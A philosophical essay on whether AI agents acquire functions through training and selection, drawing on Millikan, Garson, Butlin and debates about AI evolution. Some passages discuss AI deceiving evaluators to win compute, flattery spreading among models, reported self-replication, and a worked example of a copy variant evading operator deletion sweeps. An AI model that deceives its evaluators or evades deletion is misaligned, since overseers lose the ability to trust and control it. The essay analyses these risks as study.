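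Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets a stricter standard for when humans and AI systems would together form a new evolutionary individual, as single cells did when they gave rise to multicellular organisms. Rainey holds that the combination itself would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. AI systems that merely persist and receive updates, as present ones mostly do, could change the conditions under which humans evolve, but that would not by itself create a new individual. Garson's theory does not require one. As Dussault and Bouchard note, he claims only that differential persistence produces functions, and takes no position on whether it is natural selection. On his theory, a team could therefore have traits with functions without being an evolutionary individual.

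Rainey also observes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. This could change if a business stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system. Someone could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and produce a business like the old one. Competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produce others like themselves.

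A team made up only of software is much easier to copy than a business. Its prompts, notes and rules about which agent reports to which are all files, so an operator can duplicate the whole arrangement in one step. But an operator who copies only the best agent from each successful team is selecting agents rather than teams. The team's arrangement can acquire a function through copying only if it is copied too.

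When groups do reproduce, a trait that harms a group can take on a new role. Rainey describes experiments with microbes in which mutant cells exploited the simple groups they lived in. Under suitable conditions, these cells helped found new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new organisms. An agent that exploits its team might likewise acquire a team-level function if, for example, it was good at setting up new teams.

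A useful member of a successful team may lack a selected-effects function. Dussault and Bouchard describe the forests of Samoa, where many trees depend on flying foxes, pigeons and doves to spread their seeds. Cyclones in the early 1990s reduced one species of flying fox by 90 per cent and another by less than 10 per cent, and animals that had previously played a smaller part kept spreading the seeds. On Garson's theory, a species that has not yet contributed in this way has no function, even if the forest may later depend on it. Dussault and Bouchard therefore prefer a forward-looking account for ecology, on which a species has a function if its presence makes the ecosystem more likely to last.

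A standby agent that takes over when the main one fails is in the same position before the first failure. The forward-looking account is more useful to an engineer assessing the team's reliability, because the standby agent already makes the team more likely to keep working. But that account doesn't explain why the standby agent is there. If the standby agent later takes over successfully several times, and the operator keeps the team for that reason while disbanding teams without one, then taking over becomes its function on Garson's theory too.

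## Training as a kind of selection

Philosophers who apply the selected-effects theory to AI mostly apply it to training, not to populations. Training shapes a model's weights before anyone deploys it, so the first agents in a population might already have parts with functions. That depends on whether training is the kind of history that gives parts functions.

### One set of weights, changed step by step

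Most training works by gradient descent. The training program measures how wrong the model's output is, a quantity called the loss. It then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. For a single weight *w*, the rule is

new *w* = *w* − η × (slope of the loss at *w*),

where η sets the size of the step.

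Suppose a model with one weight, *w*, estimates the price of a bag of apples by multiplying the number of apples by *w*. A bag of two costs 6, so *w* should be 3, but it starts at 1 and the estimate is 2. If the loss is the squared error, its slope here is −16. With η at 0.05, the first step raises *w* to 1.8, and the next two raise it to 2.28 and 2.57. A language model learns in the same way, but it has billions of weights and predicts text instead of prices. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) uses the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* as an example. Given the sentence up to "in its own", the model learns to assign a higher probability to "way".

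Selection could also find the price of apples. We could start with a hundred models with random weights, discard those with the worst estimates, and copy the rest with small random changes. Both methods end near 3, but selection requires other models that did worse, whereas gradient descent changes a single model. Gradient descent compares *w* with slightly higher and lower values by calculation, without running models that have those values.

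Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless call training "a form of artificial selection". They argue that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss, because configurations that reduce errors are more likely to remain. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training moves weights in a helpful direction, but they think this makes no difference to functions. They are probably right, just as foresight makes no difference to the functions of prompts that a language model rewrites. The lack of competitors is a bigger problem. Millikan requires competitors that lacked the trait and did worse. The nearest thing to a competitor in training is the model's own earlier state, whereas even Hintze's single lineages had several offspring at each step.

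One way around the problem is to deny that functions require selection in the strict sense. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) adopts this view from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback produces functions, just as natural selection does. In both processes, a feature persists because of its effects. Shea names particular processes because persisting in this way isn't always enough to give a feature a function. In a well-known counterexample, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. On Shea's view, if training leaves a group of weights unchanged because they contribute to correct outputs, contributing to those outputs is their function.

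### Training as development

Dalla Riva instead classifies gradient descent within one training run as "developmental optimisation". In this account, the evolving population consists of whole trained models and their successors. A model reproduces when developers fine-tune it, distil it or build the next generation on it. Changes to the architecture, the data or the human feedback count as mutations.

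This classification seems to imply that training doesn't produce functions, because growth doesn't. An embryo develops lungs before it has breathed, and their function is breathing because of what its ancestors' lungs did. If training were like growth, a model trained from scratch would have no functions until it had successors.

But development includes learning as well as growth. The octopus now retreats from crabs because of what happened when it attacked one. Training is more like this than like the growth of a lung, because the model's errors determine how its weights change. Dalla Riva's main point is that the equations of population genetics describe competition between models, not a single training run. That can be true even if training gives functions to the parts of one model.

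### When training produces goals

A heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything. Butlin argues that some kinds of training likewise produce only functions, while others also give the whole system goals.

In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took one picture at a time and assigned a probability to each of 1,000 labels. The training program then adjusted the weights to make the correct label more probable. AlexNet's output had no effect on which picture came next. Its parts can acquire functions on Butlin's account, but AlexNet itself has no goal.

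In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its outputs affect what it encounters next. DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each action *a* in a situation *s*, it estimated the total reward to expect, Q(*s*, *a*). After each action it adjusted this estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*).

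R is the reward just received, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a player must choose between a coin, which is worth one point and ends the game, and a key, which is worth nothing but opens a door worth ten points. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the difference. In the first game with the key, the estimate for taking it stays at zero, but the estimate for opening the door rises to 5. In the second game, the difference for taking the key is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the player will now prefer the key because it leads to the door.

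Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. He argues that a system must have acquired its behaviour through learning sensitive to these later effects to have goals and to be an agent in a stricter sense than the usual one in computing.

Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on its history. Suppose engineers use supervised learning to train a second network to imitate a finished DQN. The copy makes the same moves, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training only compared each move with DQN's and took no account of what the move led to. DQN remains an agent even if the engineers freeze its weights. As with Swampman, this difference may seem odd, because the two systems behave identically.

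In populations that reproduce by distillation, an agent could inherit functions without having goals. If engineers distil a system because it plays well, the student's moves can have functions on Millikan's definition, since they are copies of earlier moves and exist because those moves succeeded. But on Butlin's account, a student that learns by imitation doesn't inherit the original system's goal.

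Butlin concluded that models trained only to predict text are not agents either, because their predictions during training don't affect the text that comes next. In reinforcement learning, however, each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, and the reward depends on the whole answer, so training can favour an early word because of what it makes possible later. A model that learns from long tasks, in which it edits files and rereads them, meets his condition for agency even more clearly. But its goal would be to obtain reward, regardless of what the trainers hoped the reward would measure.

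### Functions that concern the world

Training might also give a model's internal states the function of carrying information. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss whether a language model's states and outputs can be about the world or have meaning only for the people who read them. They argue that a state represents something if it carries information about it and if selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. The second condition allows for error, since a state with the function of indicating rain misrepresents the weather if it occurs on a dry day.

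Language models learn from text, but the people who wrote it interacted with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model adds another link to this chain of testimony.

Their main argument that models also meet the second condition is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes several answers to each prompt, and human workers rank them by criteria such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Whether an answer is truthful depends on facts about the world, so states that help the model answer truthfully persist because of the information they carry.

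Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models trained only to predict text, whose immediate function is to predict the next token. Models trained on board games may be an exception. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a separate program could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered this activity to match a different board position, the predicted moves changed too.

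The second result shows that the network uses the information, which gives these states a causal-role function. It does not establish that the states persisted during training because they carried the information, though this is plausible, since the legal moves depend on the board. One could test this by disabling the states at several points in training and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

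Connecting a language model to a robot does not automatically give the model's states functions that concern the world. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot carries out. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's successes do not explain why the model has any of its states.

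### The raters' link to the world

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection but argues that it selects for the wrong thing. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article appeared in 2026.) A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so the detector is selected by the same world it tracks. A human rater, by contrast, compares a text with what she already believes, and the model receives only a numerical reward. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history "borrows its world-connection" from the raters. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly argues that states in a model trained only on text represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs.

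Borrowing doesn't rule out having a function, since mate choice also produces functions. But the function of a peacock's tail is to attract peahens, and the function of a model's states may likewise be to win the raters' approval. A model that gives a convincing false answer gets the full reward, whereas a frog that swallows a pellet it mistakes for prey gets no nourishment. If the raters' beliefs are mostly true, training will favour states that carry information about the world, but it will favour them because they agree with the raters. On questions where the raters are confidently wrong, training will therefore favour the wrong answer.

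This objection is weaker when the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, because a mistake then fails even if it would convince a person, as in the frog's case. For example, a program written by a model either passes its tests or fails them, though people usually choose the tests. In a later commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, bodily states and movements together. At least some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot to act successfully.

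Cojocariu also imagines people settling on Mars with a language model trained on Earth. The settlers stop writing about going outside for fresh air, because outside is now a lethal vacuum. The model keeps suggesting it until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing. This shows that the model's states do not respond directly to its surroundings, but they may still have functions. Mars is outside the Normal conditions for the model's advice, just as a pond full of pellets is outside the Normal conditions for a frog's detector.

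A different objection is that training history is irrelevant to what researchers want to know. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to explain how well it performs its current tasks, which may differ from what training favoured. It therefore bases the functions of these states on what people design, deploy or use the model to do. This suits many engineering purposes, but it doesn't explain why a state is there. For example, if a model flatters people who want facts from it, the flattery is a fault because of what they want, but it may have arisen because of how the model was trained.

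Training can give parts of a model real functions if learning from feedback counts as the right kind of history. The trainers choose the criteria by defining the loss, instructing the raters or deciding to reward the game score, but the resulting functions depend on how those criteria worked in practice, not on what the trainers intended. If raters who are supposed to reward truth regularly prefer confident answers, sounding confident acquires the function of winning their approval.

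### A later round of selection

Selection among deployed models starts with the traits that training produced. Suppose training made a model check its answers because raters preferred correct ones. A company fine-tunes it into several versions that check more or less often, sells them all, and bases its next versions on the most successful. If customers abandon the versions that make more mistakes, checking keeps the function of preventing errors.

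Suppose customers never notice the errors, but checking makes the answers longer and the company charges by the word. If the company builds on the versions that earn the most, checking acquires the function of raising revenue. Whether it also keeps its old function depends on whether functions require recent usefulness. Fine-tuning may also introduce a new habit, such as reminding customers to renew their subscriptions. The habit acquires a function if it causes the versions that have it to leave more successors.

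Selection after training can give a trait a new function only if the deployed models differ in that trait. In the arithmetic markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, every agent ran on the same weights, so neither market could give a new function to anything in the weights. The model kept its ability to write out its working even in the token market.

When models do differ, later selection may favour abilities that training neglected. Dalla Riva points out that whether mathematics is valid may have little effect on which word comes next, so text prediction only weakly favours the ability to tell valid from invalid mathematics. That ability may matter much more to users and for benchmark scores. If developers keep and build on models that have it, it can acquire a function that it did not get from text prediction. In Dalla Riva's experiment with populations of very small language models, selection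 between models reduced their average error, though only weakly. The assumptions behind this result are less likely to hold in a commercial market, where a model's success may depend on which other models are available and the tasks may change before selection has had much effect.

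## Selection that no designer controls

When developers build on the models that sell best, they choose which models leave successors, but customers largely determine that choice, and the winning traits may be ones nobody wanted. It isn't obvious whether a designer controls such a process. That question combines several questions, since a designer can have tight control over a population of agents in one respect and none in another.

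### Darwin's scale

Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with domestic animals and plants, and distinguished two ways people change them. In methodical selection, a breeder picks parents to produce a particular change. In unconscious selection, people only try to have good animals. A man who keeps pointers breeds from his best dogs without any wish to alter the breed, but enough such choices change it. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that Darwin used unconscious selection to prepare his readers for natural selection, in which nobody chooses.

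One scale is enough for dogs because most of the circumstances stay the same. For software we have to ask five questions separately:

- Who makes the variants?
- Who sets the criterion of success?
- Who does the copying?
- Who can stop the process?
- Did anyone foresee the trait that won?

Darwin's two kinds of breeding differ only on the last question. In both, people wait for variants to turn up, decide which animals are good, arrange the matings and can stop whenever they like. With AI agents, the answers can combine in ways they never did with farm animals. For example, a language model that can predict fairly well what will work may write the new prompts, while customers who have never heard of prompts decide which agents survive.

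Boudry and Friederich discuss the first two questions and think the criterion matters more. They argue that even if variation is random, intelligent selectors make all the difference to what is selected for. Different parties can also control the criterion and the copying. *Embodied artificial evolution* contrasts evolutionary computing, where one central program normally runs reproduction and removal, with populations of robots that would themselves "decide" when and with whom to mate. A user could still set part of the criterion for these robots, without doing any of the copying, by adding a score for some task to the environment's selection pressures.

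### Domesticated or feral

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that natural selection will therefore tend to make them selfish and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions apply to dog breeding as well as to evolution in the wild, but that selection tends to produce selfishness only when nobody guides it. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The dogs varied, passed on their temperaments and left different numbers of puppies, yet they became meek rather than selfish.

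By the usual criterion, animals are domesticated if people control their reproduction, and they go feral when they escape that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. They do not infer from this that the systems are safe. An army that selects AI weapons for lethality, for example, has domesticated them by this criterion.

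They also list ways in which AI evolution differs from textbook evolution. Engineers borrow from competing systems and sometimes replace a whole design, while most animals inherit only from their parents and change in small steps. These differences make it harder to predict how whole agents will evolve, but they matter less for functions. If a company copies a line from a rival's prompt because it worked there, the line in the company's own agents is still a copy of one that succeeded, whichever lineage it came from.

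The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels were more pessimistic in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios, but they don't think breeding is safe either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that livestock breeders selected traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape.

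Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes at length another objection to the comparison with domestication. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, and this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people who never coordinated their choices produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. Their different tastes pulled the breeds in different directions, and he thinks having diverse selectors likewise makes it less likely that every AI lineage will turn selfish. If criminals select systems that evade filters, the harm comes from the criminals' aims, much as the harm of cigarettes comes from tobacco companies' pursuit of profit.

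The two sides are partly answering different questions. Boudry is right that people still set the criterion when thousands of them choose independently. But each controls only their own copies and none could stop the process, which is what worries Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry's answer about cognitive ability is less persuasive. He points out that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, and getting better at chess would not help it mislead its owner. The worry is about systems that could use the same abilities to do their work and to mislead their owners.

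In July, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's argument together with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They say that breeders of complex AI systems can test only the systems' outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the failure about nine times out of ten. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities are not yet a result of evolution, but argue that they allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

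Boudry replied that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but dogs did not become able to behave differently when a breeder was watching. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how near the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both the model and the system around it.

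### Interests and selfishness

In his exchange *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that deception in the biological sense requires something that stands to gain from it. Genes have interests in this sense because their future numbers depend on their effects. A deployed language model has none, he argues, because its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, which argues that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases. If companies remove the deception they notice, a model's propagation does depend on whether its deception succeeds. A model may pass the habit on to its successors if it misleads its testers, but not if they catch it. Showing that this has happened would take evidence from an actual series of models. Boudry asks for many generations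 in which deceptive systems outcompete honest ones, which is a reasonable demand for an elaborate adaptation, but a selected-effects function can arise from much less selection.

Deception of this kind would not require a selfish agent. In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao accept that evolutionary AI is dangerous but reject selfishness as the explanation. Pilgrim and colleagues cite them among those who warn of uncontrolled evolution. The arithmetic markets illustrate how the danger can arise without selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues note that agents with low costs and useless answers resemble the selfish systems that Hendrycks described, though no agent was pursuing its own interest.

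Docile systems can be a problem too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich, and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive or sycophantic instead of domineering. It warns that such systems will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. If flattery spreads because users keep the agents that flatter them, its function is to please users, regardless of its effect on their judgment. Dependence on people doesn't guarantee docility, either. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI systems reproduce only to the extent that people reciprocate, yet selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone.

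### Agents that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers a population in which people control the selection criterion and the computing, but AI programs design their own successors. Unlike puppies or calves, these successors may differ radically from their parents. People cannot choose what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing its successors will receive, and this amount is the program's fitness.

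In each round, the quantity of program *n* is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t),

where the sum runs over every program *m* of the previous round. Here yₘ is the quantity of program *m*, fₘ is its fitness and Qₙₘ is the probability that it designs *n*. No program ever recurs, so the population moves outwards along a branching tree and never settles into a balance between selection and mutation as a population of organisms might.

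The long-run growth of a program's lineage depends on the fitness of the program's descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one round, A's lineage is twice as large as B's. After three rounds, it is smaller, at 2 against 2.25, and its share of the population keeps shrinking from then on. Harris calls a lineage's average growth factor over the long run its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

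Average fitness does not have to rise. If every program designs only one successor and each is worse than the last, people can only keep funding the line of programs or end it. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and will only ever copy itself. Locked copies preserve whatever level the population has reached, and those with higher fitness outgrow the rest. A fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as its parent is not enough, because that successor's descendants may be less fit, and average fitness can then rise and fall forever.

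The drawback of this guarantee is that locked copies take over, so nearly the whole population eventually consists of programs that design nothing new. An operator could supply something like a locked copy by keeping the old files and rerunning them, and would then be doing some of the copying as well as setting the criterion.

Harris shows that when human evaluators decide how much computing a program's successors get, and a program can raise its score either by being capable or by deceiving the evaluators, selection will favour both qualities. For example, a program with 6 points for capability and 3 for deception gets more computing than an honest one with 8 points for capability. On the selected-effects theory, the deception acquires the function of raising the scores evaluators give, even though the evaluators set the criterion, control the computing and want honest programs.

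Harris suggests that basing reproduction on an objective task instead of human judgment could reduce this risk. That would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, but an objective criterion can still reward the wrong thing. The token market counted tokens perfectly, yet its agents became useless at arithmetic. Harris's theorems imply only that people will benefit from high fitness to the extent that fitter programs are also more useful. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, even a population with high average fitness might be disastrous. The model also simplifies the situation, because its programs do not communicate or change their designs in response to what people do.

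### Where actual cases fall

Most selection among AI agents today probably resembles the breeding of pointers. Pilgrim and colleagues say their market captures how people try different prompts, drop those that perform badly and copy those that do well. An operator who does this wants a good agent for the job at hand and may give no thought to how the population of prompts is changing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) automates more of the process. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests that version on programming problems. Boudry reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see such techniques as moving closer to an ecosystem. He objects that people chose the problems, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. By that standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine counts as selective breeding, even though no person writes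 or picks the individual variants.

A team led by Aaron Walsman at Harvard's Kempner Institute went further and removed the score. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes one of their simulated worlds, a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares with 10,000 agents. Each agent is a small program, not a language model, and is controlled by a neural network. It must find food and water to survive, and when it reproduces, random mutations alter its offspring's network. The agents receive no reward and learn nothing during their lives.

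In worlds where food lay far from water, agents with better sensors, such as an internal compass, evolved to make long trips between the two. These agents outcompeted their neighbours because of the trips, so the trips have the function of supplying food and water. In small worlds, useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then vanished through early accidents or the spread of harmful mutations, while in large worlds it had time to become established.

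The researchers who built the Kempner worlds influenced the selection criterion, for example by deciding where to put the water, and they could have ended the simulation at any time. One could object that they therefore controlled the selection, and *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* argues that experiments in its own field model artificial selection, not natural selection. But unlike in a typical experiment of that kind, nobody compared the agents and chose the best. Someone who moves fish to a colder lake likewise affects which fish survive without picking any of them.

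Tierra, an older experiment, is a clearer case of a trait that nobody specified. Tom Ray created it more than 30 years ago, and in it small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts how parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Resistant hosts followed, and then parasites of the parasites. If the shorter programs spread because skipping those steps saved resources, then skipping them had a function.

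Conway's Automaton, an agent released in February 2026 that must pay for its own computing, would take such competition outside the laboratory. According to *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026), its software checks the balance of its digital wallet, economises when money is short and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can buy servers and access to models with cryptocurrency, without an account or human registration. Its maker, who uses the name Sigil, announced it as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human".

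That announcement is a claim about what the Automaton can do. Christopher writes that the marketplace for computing has yet to be verified to work at any meaningful scale, and reports no population of Automatons in which some types displaced others. Evidence of selection would have to include records of several Automatons that differed, showing which ran out of money, what their copies inherited, and who paid for the copies. If a parent funds its copies from its own earnings, traits that increase those earnings could spread, but if an owner pays, the owner is doing at least some of the selecting.

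The Automaton's thrift isn't evidence of selection either, because someone programmed it to economise when its balance is low. The agents in the token market had no such instruction at the start, and thrift became common among them only because spendthrift agents went bankrupt.

The cases give different answers to the questions about variants, criterion and copying:

| Case | Who or what makes the variants | What sets the criterion | Who or what does the copying |
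|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' prompts | People or a language model | Operators' choices | Operators |
| Arithmetic markets | A language model | A payment rule that researchers wrote | The researchers' software |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model | Programming tests that people chose | The system's software |
| Kempner worlds | Random mutation | Survival in a world that researchers built | Agents reproducing in the simulation |
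| Tierra | Random mutation | Competition for memory and processing time | The programs themselves |
| Conway's Automaton | The agent, if it improves itself as claimed | Ability to pay for computing | The agent, according to its maker |

People could stop the process in every case except perhaps the last. An Automaton without a registered owner may have nobody responsible for switching it off, though whoever runs its servers still could. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the project partly because such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI.

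Whether anyone foresaw a trait does not affect whether it has a function. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they knew that accuracy and token use are correlated in language models, and they wanted to show that selection on one can change the other. They had good reason to expect the mistakes as well as the shorter answers, but that did not give the mistakes a function.

### Whether control matters to function

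The selected-effects theory allows minds to do the selecting, so a breeder's choice can give a trait a function just as an unsupervised market can. Boudry and Friederich mention the floppy ears of cocker spaniels. People found the ears cute and bred more dogs that had them, so the ears' function is to appeal to people, even though the dogs are fully domesticated.

Boudry and Friederich think it is misleading to say that spaniel genes manipulate people into copying them. This description adds nothing when we already know that people liked the ears. Saying that the ears have the function of appealing to people gives the same explanation, but adds that an ear which appeals to no one has failed at something. Describing genes as selfish is a way of saying whose advantage a trait serves, which the selected-effects theory does not need to settle.

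Control does change whose purposes help to explain the function. When a breeder sets out to produce meeker dogs and succeeds, the breeder's wish partly explains why the dogs are meek. In unconscious selection, people's wishes still help to explain the result, but not in the way they would choose. Suppose a company shuts down the agents that draw the most complaints, and the surviving agents are those that never tell customers how to complain. The company's wish for fewer complaints helps to explain why this habit spread. But the company wanted satisfied customers, and the habit's function is to keep dissatisfied customers from complaining.

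We can test whether a human purpose belongs in the explanation of a trait by asking whether the trait would have spread if people had wanted something else. If breeders had disliked floppy ears, spaniels would not have them. In the Kempner worlds, long trips would have spread among the agents whatever the researchers wanted, unless their wishes led them to change the simulation, for example by moving the food or altering the sensors.

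A purpose can also help to explain a trait that defeats that purpose. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that imperfect attempts to control reproduction select most strongly for ways of escaping control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose an operator regularly sweeps its computers for unauthorised copies of an agent. Between sweeps, each copy becomes eight. The sweep deletes 90 per cent of ordinary copies but only 80 per cent of a rare variant that uses less memory and is harder to notice. On average, the number of ordinary copies falls by 20 per cent each round, while the number of variant copies rises by 60 per cent. If there are 1,000 ordinary copies and one variant copy at the start, there will be about 107 ordinary copies and 110 variant copies after ten rounds.

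Without the sweeps, both kinds would multiply eightfold in every round, and the variant would remain one in a thousand. The variant's low memory use has the function of avoiding deletion only because the operator was trying to delete the variant. The operator made none of the variants, did none of the copying and could not stop the process, but set the criterion by which the variant succeeded.

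## Functions that come from a designer

An AI agent can have a function before any selection occurs. If someone writes an agent to solve arithmetic problems, it can succeed or fail at that task before anyone has copied it. Millikan's theory covers such cases with derived proper functions, which an item gets from the function of whatever produced it. An agent in an evolving population can therefore have one function from its designer and another from selection, and the two may conflict.

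### The chameleon's colour

Millikan's example is a chameleon that takes on the colour of whatever it is sitting on. (Roloff acknowledges in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that real chameleons may change colour partly to signal to one another.) The mechanism that rearranges the pigment in its skin has the direct proper function of matching the chameleon to its background, whatever colour that is, because earlier chameleons that matched their backgrounds escaped predators. Millikan compares the mechanism to an adding machine, which may show 237 one time and 257,000 the next but always gives the sum of the numbers entered.

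Now put the chameleon on a brown branch:

1. The mechanism has the function of matching the skin to the background, and thereby hiding the chameleon from predators.
2. The background is brown, so for the moment the mechanism has the function of turning the skin brown. Millikan calls this an adapted function, and it lapses when the chameleon moves to a green leaf.
3. The brown colour has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism hides the chameleon by producing that colour. This is a derived proper function.

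The chameleon's brown colour does not have every function of the mechanism that produces it. Roloff explains that a function passes from a mechanism to its product only if the mechanism performs that function by first making the product. If the same skin cells also kept the chameleon warm by a separate process, warming the chameleon would not be a function of the brown colour.

A product can have a derived function even if nothing like it has existed before. A chameleon on a tartan blanket might produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever shown, and the pattern would still have the function of hiding it. A faulty product can have a derived function too. If the skin turns out too red, the colour has the same function but fails to perform it. The mechanism only has to work roughly as it did when it succeeded in the past. Roloff points out that Millikan needs this leeway because she treats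 beliefs as products with derived functions, and without it no belief could be false.

But a mechanism that has no function cannot give one to its products, so the secretion of a newly mutated gland has no derived function, however useful it is.

Garson finds the distinction between direct and derived functions cumbersome. He thinks Millikan first denies functions to things that are not copies and then gives them functions of a lesser kind. Roloff replies that derived functions only redescribe functions that mechanisms already have. If we accept that a mechanism is for matching an animal's skin to its background, and that the background is brown, we need no further theory to conclude that the mechanism is for turning the skin brown.

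### First tools and copied designs

Millikan applies the same reasoning to people. Our capacity to form desires and intentions evolved, and its function is to produce ones that benefit us when we carry them out. A desire can have a function even if nobody has had it before. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of wanting to climb Mount Everest backward. A tool that someone makes to carry out an intention in turn gets its function from that intention.

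A designer's intention can explain how something has a function when it is the first of its kind. *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of the first zipper, which had the function of joining two edges of clothing even though no earlier zipper had done so. On Millikan's theory, this function came from the inventor's intention. If the first zipper had jammed, it would have failed to perform its function. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons (2020)* denies that intentions are purposeful only because of their biological function. If that is right, the zipper can still get its function from the inventor's intention, but the explanation doesn't have to go back to evolution.

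An artifact's function, like a heart's, depends on how it came to exist. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, rejects the idea that a maker's intention determines what an artifact is for, because it would take "magic or something like it" to deposit a goal in an inanimate object. But the maker's intention doesn't have to put anything in the object, since the history that gives a heart its function isn't inside the heart either.

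Eaton argues more persuasively that intentions are not the only source of an artifact's function. Thomas Edison saw the phonograph as a machine for taking dictation, making talking books for the blind and recording the last words of the dying. Playing music was almost an afterthought. But people bought phonographs for music, and manufacturers kept the changes that made the phonographs better at playing it. So playing music became the function of later phonographs, regardless of what Edison had intended for the first.

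A screwdriver usually has the same function from both sources. Manufacturers have copied the design for generations because earlier screwdrivers turned screws, so turning screws is its direct proper function. The maker of a particular screwdriver also intended it to turn screws, so turning screws is also its derived function. Someone who picks it up to mend a door gives it a more specific derived function, driving particular screws into that door.

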